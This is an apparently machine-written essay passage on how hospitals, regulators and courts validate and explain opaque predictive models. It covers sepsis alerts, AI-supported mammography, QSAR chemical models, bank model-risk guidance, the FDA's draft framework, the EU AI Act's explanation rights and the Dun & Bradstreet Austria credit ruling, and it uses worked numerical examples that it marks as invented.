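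The result also does not automatically apply elsewhere. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the comparison would be different, and the benefit might be too.

### The case for testing without explanation

Several writers on medical ethics say a hospital should not reject a system like this just because nobody can explain it yet, and have called a preference for interpretable but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to them in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

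The argument starts by comparing medicine with engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because people know almost all the forces involved. Doctors understand the body much less completely. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials and experience justified both treatments.

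Convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group.

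Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, since an experienced doctor may be unable to say what made a patient look ill. If a readable model detects fewer cancers than an opaque one, choosing the readable model harms patients. On this view, the pneumonia model's asthma pattern was not a defect, and hospitals should simply restrict each model to the task it was tested on.

A related argument is that explanations can do harm. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi gives this warning in the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a similar argument by Babic and colleagues that explanations can produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. For example, a heat map over the correct part of a lung could persuade a doctor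 to accept a wrong diagnosis.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a talk in which Ghassemi still recommended explanations for auditing and monitoring systems, to catch flaws and biases. SHAP scores have proved useful for this.

The argument is right that trial evidence should come before explanation, because no explanation can replace a trial and a good trial result stands even if the accepted explanation turns out to be false. But the argument applies only to systems that somebody has tested properly. Hundreds of hospitals used the first sepsis model before independent researchers published a proper evaluation, so for several years their doctors had neither an explanation nor good evidence.

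### Rare failures, changed conditions and reasons

Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss rare failures. Suppose the software gave low scores to every tumour of a type that makes up one in 500 breast cancers. The AI group had 420 known cancers, 338 from screening and 82 from the following two years. The chance that none was of this type is

(1 − 1/500)⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.43

If the system missed a rare tumour and the single radiologist missed it too, it would look like any other interval cancer. Someone inspecting a readable model might notice such a gap. Researchers can test an opaque model on known examples of rare tumours, but only for types they think of.

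The comparison with aspirin is weaker when conditions change, because an aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model depends on local equipment, laboratory routines and record-keeping. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model's first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, journalists at STAT found that its accuracy had also fallen over time. Evidence about a model therefore goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug. Knowing something about what the model uses would help a hospital foresee which changes matter, such as a new policy on ordering antibiotics.

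Patients may also feel entitled to reasons. In MASAI, radiologists decided whom to recall, so a woman could ask one of them what looked suspicious. She could also learn that about 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. But a woman whose mammogram had only one reader because of a low score could not find out why the score was low. The problem is more serious when a patient is refused treatment because of a score that no doctor can check independently.

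*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors justify decisions and can make doctors more accurate when they work with AI. A trial could test whether the explanations improve accuracy. Using them to justify decisions is risky, because an explanation may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its output. When patients need the actual grounds for a decision, perhaps to contest it, validation cannot replace a model that people can read. Legal duties to give reasons are a separate matter.

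### A sequence for validation

These cases and objections suggest an order of work for a hospital that wants to use an opaque model:

1. Fix the intended use, including who will act on the output and when. "Predict sepsis" is too vague. "Find patients whose doctors do not yet suspect sepsis" tells researchers which predictions to count.
2. Test the finished model on outside data, including the hospital's own, and count alerts as staff will receive them.
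3. Check calibration and subgroups. Epic's second score is not a probability, so each hospital has to find out what a given score means for its patients. To detect 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia one of 37.
4. Run the model silently, calculating live scores without showing them to anyone. Tufts, the Boston-area system, did this before Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the results.
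5. Test the effect on decisions and outcomes, if possible by randomising patients, doctors or wards.
6. Monitor the model for as long as it is in use.
7. Set a rule for withdrawal before the launch.

An overall score can hide large differences between subgroups. With a threshold of 25, the model at Tufts raised a false alarm for about a third of the patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, but for fewer than 1% of those under 34. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, and the model missed about two-thirds of them. It performed similarly across racial groups. Wong and colleagues found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

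The silent run matters because alerts can change the data used to judge them. Both studies counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts these orders, a doubtful case may count as sepsis and the alert as correct, which is a mild form of self-fulfilling prediction. Wong and colleagues consider this possible in their study, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the launch.

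Time to antibiotics is a natural measure of a sepsis alert's effect on decisions. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics when doctors used Epic's first model. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised emergency-department trial that tested an early warning system using the same kind of measure.

### Choosing an alert threshold

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 stays a year, 300 of them with sepsis, and its silent run gives the following results for three thresholds. The figures are invented but close to those in the studies.

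| Threshold | Cases detected | True alerts | False alerts | Checks per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 120 | 388 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 60% | 180 | 970 | 6.4 |
| Low | 80% | 240 | 2,425 | 11.1 |

The staff decide that they can manage up to 15 checks for each additional case, which makes the medium threshold the right one by their own standard. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one finds 60 more cases and requires 642 more checks, or about 11 for each additional case. Moving from medium to low also finds 60 more cases but requires 1,515 more checks, or about 25 for each. The low threshold averages only 11.1 checks per case overall, but the staff's limit applies to the additional cases.

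This calculation counts every true alert as useful. If doctors already suspected sepsis in 120 of the 180 detected cases, the alert could speed up treatment for only 60 patients, and the hospital would need about 19 checks (1,150 / 60) for each of them. It might then decide not to use the alert.

A hospital also can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. Where 1% of stays involve sepsis, a model that detects 60% of cases and raises false alarms for 10% of other patients produces 60 true alerts and 990 false ones per 10,000 stays. Staff would have to check 17.5 patients for each case detected instead of 6.4, even though the model is equally good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

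### Monitoring and withdrawal

Some failures are slow to appear in the outcomes that matter most. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year with AI support can expect about 16 interval cancers, and chance alone will make the number vary between roughly 8 and 23. A system that became 20% worse would add only about three a year, and the clinic would wait up to two years to count them. The clinic therefore also needs faster signals, such as the share of women with the top score, the recall rate and the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women.

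A software update can change these signals. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the top score determines who gets a second reader, so the updated system is not quite the one the trial tested. A clinic can at least run the new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes before switching.

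Successful alerts also make monitoring harder, as in the example of the preventive heart drug, because a case of sepsis that staff prevent looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues say this kind of problem has no standard solution. If doctors consider it ethical, one option is to withhold alerts for a small, randomly chosen share of patients and compare them with the rest.

A withdrawal rule is most useful if the people responsible agree on it before they know the results. MASAI's researchers set a lower safety limit of three detected cancers per 1,000 women, according to Healthcare in Europe. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that in the interim analysis of 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1. The limit was loose, because a system could have missed about 40% of the cancers that standard reading detects and still passed.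 But it could reveal a disastrous failure early, before the stricter test of interval cancers was complete.

A hospital might decide to suspend the sepsis alert in the example if fewer than 10% of its alerts were correct over three months, or if it detected fewer than half of all cases. Without such a limit, a poor model can stay in use for a long time. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the replacement, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

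Hospitals also need a plan for working without the model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

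## What regulators ask of a model that cannot be fully explained

The hospitals that tested the sepsis alert largely chose their own checks, but regulators of chemicals, banks and medicines have had to decide what evidence to accept for models that nobody can fully explain. EU law also gives some rights to the people affected by a model's output. None of these regimes requires a complete account of a model's calculations.

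| Rules | What to explain | To whom | What may stand in for a full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles for chemicals | What the model predicts, how to run it and which chemicals it covers | Regulators | Measured performance on the chemicals it covers |
| US bank guidance | Design, assumptions and limits | Independent reviewers | Comparison with other models and with real outcomes |
| FDA draft on drugs | Why the output is credible for one stated use | The FDA | Evidence in proportion to the risk |
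| EU AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret and use the output | The organisation using the system | Instructions that state accuracy and known limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | A clear account of those elements |
| EU data protection law | How the system used the person's data | The person affected | How different data would have changed the result |

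### Chemicals and the domain of applicability

Companies can estimate how toxic a chemical is from its structure, which may spare them an animal test. Toxicologists call a model of this kind a QSAR, short for quantitative structure-activity relationship. In November 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on principles for validating such models, as OECD (2023) recounts. ASCCT's *The New OECD (Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, a webinar for toxicologists, lists five:

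- A defined endpoint. "Toxic" is too vague, but a laboratory can measure the concentration that kills half the fish in a tank within 96 hours.
- An unambiguous algorithm, so that two people who enter the same molecule get the same answer.
- A defined domain of applicability, which is the range of chemicals for which the model should be reliable.
- Suitable measures of how well the model fits its training data and predicts new cases.
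- A mechanistic interpretation, "if possible".

An algorithm can be unambiguous but still opaque, like a neural network with published weights. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024), which is mainly for regulators, covers models built with any technique.

The mechanistic interpretation concerns chemistry more than the model's internal workings. If a model predicts that certain molecules cause mutations, and chemists know that these molecules react with DNA, the reaction gives a toxicologist a reason to believe the prediction, independent of the model's test results. Because of the words "if possible", a model can be acceptable without a mechanistic interpretation.

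The domain of applicability matters because a model can score well on average and still predict poorly for an unusual chemical. In an invented example, a model predicts toxicity to fish from how much better a chemical dissolves in oil than in water, measured on a logarithmic scale. Its developers fitted a straight line to 60 chemicals with values from 1 to 5. A prediction at 3 is an interpolation because the training data include chemicals on both sides, while a prediction at 8 is an extrapolation. The predicted toxicity keeps rising beyond 5, but a chemical with a value of 8 may barely dissolve in water, so the fish may absorb very little of it.

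With several inputs, it isn't enough to check each range separately. If the training chemicals were either small and soluble in water or large and oily, a small, oily molecule would fall within both ranges but resemble none of them. Developers can instead calculate

d(x) = average distance from chemical x to the five most similar training chemicals

and accept a prediction only if d(x) is below a limit fixed in advance. Even this can fail, because the distance depends on which properties somebody chose to measure. A molecule could match its neighbours in size and oiliness but contain a reactive group that none of them has.

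*Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (Gissi, 2023), a talk by an official of the European Chemicals Agency, treats the validity of a model separately from the reliability of a single prediction. An assessor should check both whether the prediction is an interpolation and how accurate the model is for similar substances. If the model's estimates are usually within a factor of two but are wrong by a factor of ten for the five most similar chemicals, its overall score is a poor guide to the reliability of that prediction.

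According to COM, a British advisory committee on mutagenicity, the agency recommends that companies follow these principles when they use such models under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

### Independent challenge in banks

From 2011, US bank supervisors relied on a letter known as SR 11-7 for guidance on managing model risk. On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers a neural network that scores loans but not generative or agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to request information, according to KPMG.

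The guidance keeps a central idea of the 2011 letter, "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to get them corrected. An analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't delay the launch can't provide effective challenge.

These reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data. The Federal Reserve accepts that evaluating the theory behind a model is not always practical, and that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may work better. Comparison seems safer, because attribution scores can mislead badly. A bank that compares its network with a readable additive model also learns how much accuracy it would lose by switching, which is close to what Rudin wants organisations to report.

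Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank expects 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

if borrowers default independently. In that case 260 defaults would be more than four standard deviations too many, which chance could hardly explain. In reality a recession can push many borrowers into default together, so the excess might reflect a bad model or a changed economy. In either case the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

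Limits on use are necessary because even a sound, accurate model can be risky if misapplied. A model built for mortgages might rank credit-card customers poorly, so a bank needs further analysis before extending it to them. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can restrict the model's use, monitor it more closely and tell users about its limitations.

Banks also buy models whose code they can't see. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to learn how such a model was designed and what data was used to develop it, and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The Michigan researchers similarly tested Epic's sepsis model by comparing its outputs with patients' outcomes.

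### Credibility for one use in drug decisions

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It concerns models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and does not cover drug discovery. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains that a company has to establish whether a model's output is credible for a specific "context of use". The draft sets out seven steps:

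1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will inform the answer.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The first step would have helped in the pneumonia project, because its records could show which patients would die in hospital but not which could safely stay at home.

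The risk depends on how much influence the model has and how harmful a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company uses a model to identify trial participants whose livers a new drug may be damaging. If every participant also has a weekly blood test, the model has limited influence. If participants with reassuring scores skip the blood test, a single mistake could be fatal, and the company needs much stronger evidence. The company could also lower the risk by bringing back the test, without changing or explaining the model.

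The company presents its evidence to the FDA, and the two can agree early about what to submit. This does not directly help a patient who wants to know why a model gave them a certain score.

The framework was still a draft in 2026. The FDA took comments on it until 7 April 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists the January 2025 document alongside guiding principles from January 2026.

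### Two articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system, such as a software company, from its deployer, such as a bank that uses it. Article 13 sets out what providers of high-risk systems must tell deployers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* page, a deployer must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". The Act therefore appears to allow systems whose output can be explained only to a limited extent, as long as deployers can still interpret it.

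Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas, including employment, education and credit assessment but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

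Articles 13 and 86 have different start dates. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices. The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Article 86. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so Article 86 has applied since then.

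Deployers therefore have a duty to explain decisions 16 months before providers have to supply the information that would help them do it. A bank might dispute that it has the duty yet, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Courts may have to decide how much of Article 86 people can use before December 2027.

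### A refused phone contract

A person refused credit by an automated system already has a firmer right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq.

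The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. But the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

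In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not explained its method properly. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that ruling, even though the company had provided nothing more. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert recommended giving her the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

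In response to the Austrian court's questions, the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that EU law gives a person the right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't follow either one.

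The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a company might write that the application would have succeeded if the applicant's income had been €200 higher. The company can test this causal claim about the model by rerunning it with the higher income. Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not rule out such an explanation, because it does not limit partial explanations.

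If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. It left CK's case to the court in Vienna, but Dun & Bradstreet has to explain any difference between her real profile and the one she received.

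### Plausible stories and reasons to contest

One objection to these European rules is that they reward explanations for sounding plausible. Words such as "clear", "meaningful" and "concise" describe how an explanation reads. The person receiving it usually can't inspect the model, so a plausible explanation may satisfy them whether or not it matches how the model works.

Even a true explanation can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a lender calculates

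points = 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 15 if the postcode is on a list

and requires 30 points. An applicant who earns €2,500 a month, has lived at the same address for five years and has a listed postcode gets 25 + 10 − 15 = 20 points. The lender writes, "You would have qualified with an income of €3,500." This is correct, but the applicant would also have qualified with another postcode. They can't easily argue with the income requirement, but they might have a strong complaint about the postcode, especially if it stands in for ethnic origin.

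The usual reply is that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know why a company made them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, makes this argument in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). A model with a high AUC ranks applicants well overall, but it can still be wrong about someone whose file contains a stranger's debt, and only a reason that mentions the debt would reveal the mistake.

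CK's case supports both sides. The explanation she received was apparently false, but it helped her because she could point out that a very good score did not fit with a refusal. Without it, she would have had less to take to court.

The reply shows why people need reasons, but someone still has to check that the reasons are true. The Court's words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the ruling, says people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. A letter that never mentioned the postcode would seem not to meet that standard.

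An authority with access to the model could easily check the letters by taking a random sample of 100 refusals, making the change described in each letter, and seeing whether the model then approves the application. If 5% of all letters were false, the probability that the sample contained at least one false letter would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Changing the other inputs in turn would also reveal factors the letters left out, such as the postcode.

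### A validation statement for a credit model

The rules for chemicals, banks, drugs and personal data suggest what an honest account of an opaque credit model could include. Suppose a lender has followed a validation sequence like the one for hospitals and tested its model on 12,000 loans that it granted under its old lending rules. The results in this example are invented.

| Estimated risk of default | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
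|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 5,000 | 60 | 57 |
| 2% to 5% | 4,000 | 132 | 138 |
| 5% to 8% | 2,000 | 126 | 131 |
| Above 8% | 1,000 | 120 | 154 |

Below 8% the predictions are close to the outcomes. Above 8% there were 34 more defaults than predicted, over three standard deviations if borrowers default independently. The lender can still use the model to turn down risky applications, because it correctly places these borrowers in the riskiest group. It should not use the estimates to set interest rates for them. It might write:

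> The model estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan of €1,000 to €15,000 will default within a year. The lender approves applications with an estimate below 8%. It does not use the model to set interest rates, because the model underestimates higher risks. The lender fitted the model to loans from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on 12,000 loans from 2024. The AUC was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.78). Among loans with an estimate below 8%, the model predicted 318 defaults and 326 occurred. Only 190 of the borrowers were under 25, too few to judge its accuracy for them. The model covers applicants aged 21 to 70 with a monthly income of €1,200 to €6,000 and at least one year of credit history. Loan officers decide all other applications without it. The test includes only people who received a loan, so it does not show how many rejected applicants would have repaid. To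 find out, the lender will approve a randomly chosen 2% of applicants whose estimate is between 8% and 12%. A team that did not build the model reviewed it and could have stopped its launch. The team will withdraw the model if defaults exceed predictions by more than 25% for two consecutive quarters. Every rejected applicant receives a list of the inputs used, with the smallest change to each, if any, that would have brought the estimate below 8% on its own. The lender finds these changes by rerunning the model, so they describe the model's behaviour and do not show what would make a person more likely to repay.

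A sentence such as "a low income raises the risk" has at least three meanings. It could describe a pattern among borrowers, how the model calculates risk, or the effect of having less money. Stating which one is meant makes clear what evidence the lender needs.

| Wording | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "is associated with" | A low income is associated with default. | Default rates at different incomes, from a stated group of borrowers, with the uncertainty |
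| "the model's output changes when" | The model's output changes from 9.1% to 7.8% when the income entered rises from €1,900 to €2,150. | Reruns of the model with only that input changed, for this applicant. A general claim needs reruns for many applicants across the domain |
| "causes" | Sending payment reminders causes fewer defaults. | A randomised trial, or observational data together with causal assumptions that the lender states and defends |

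An attribution score does not justify any of these phrases on its own.
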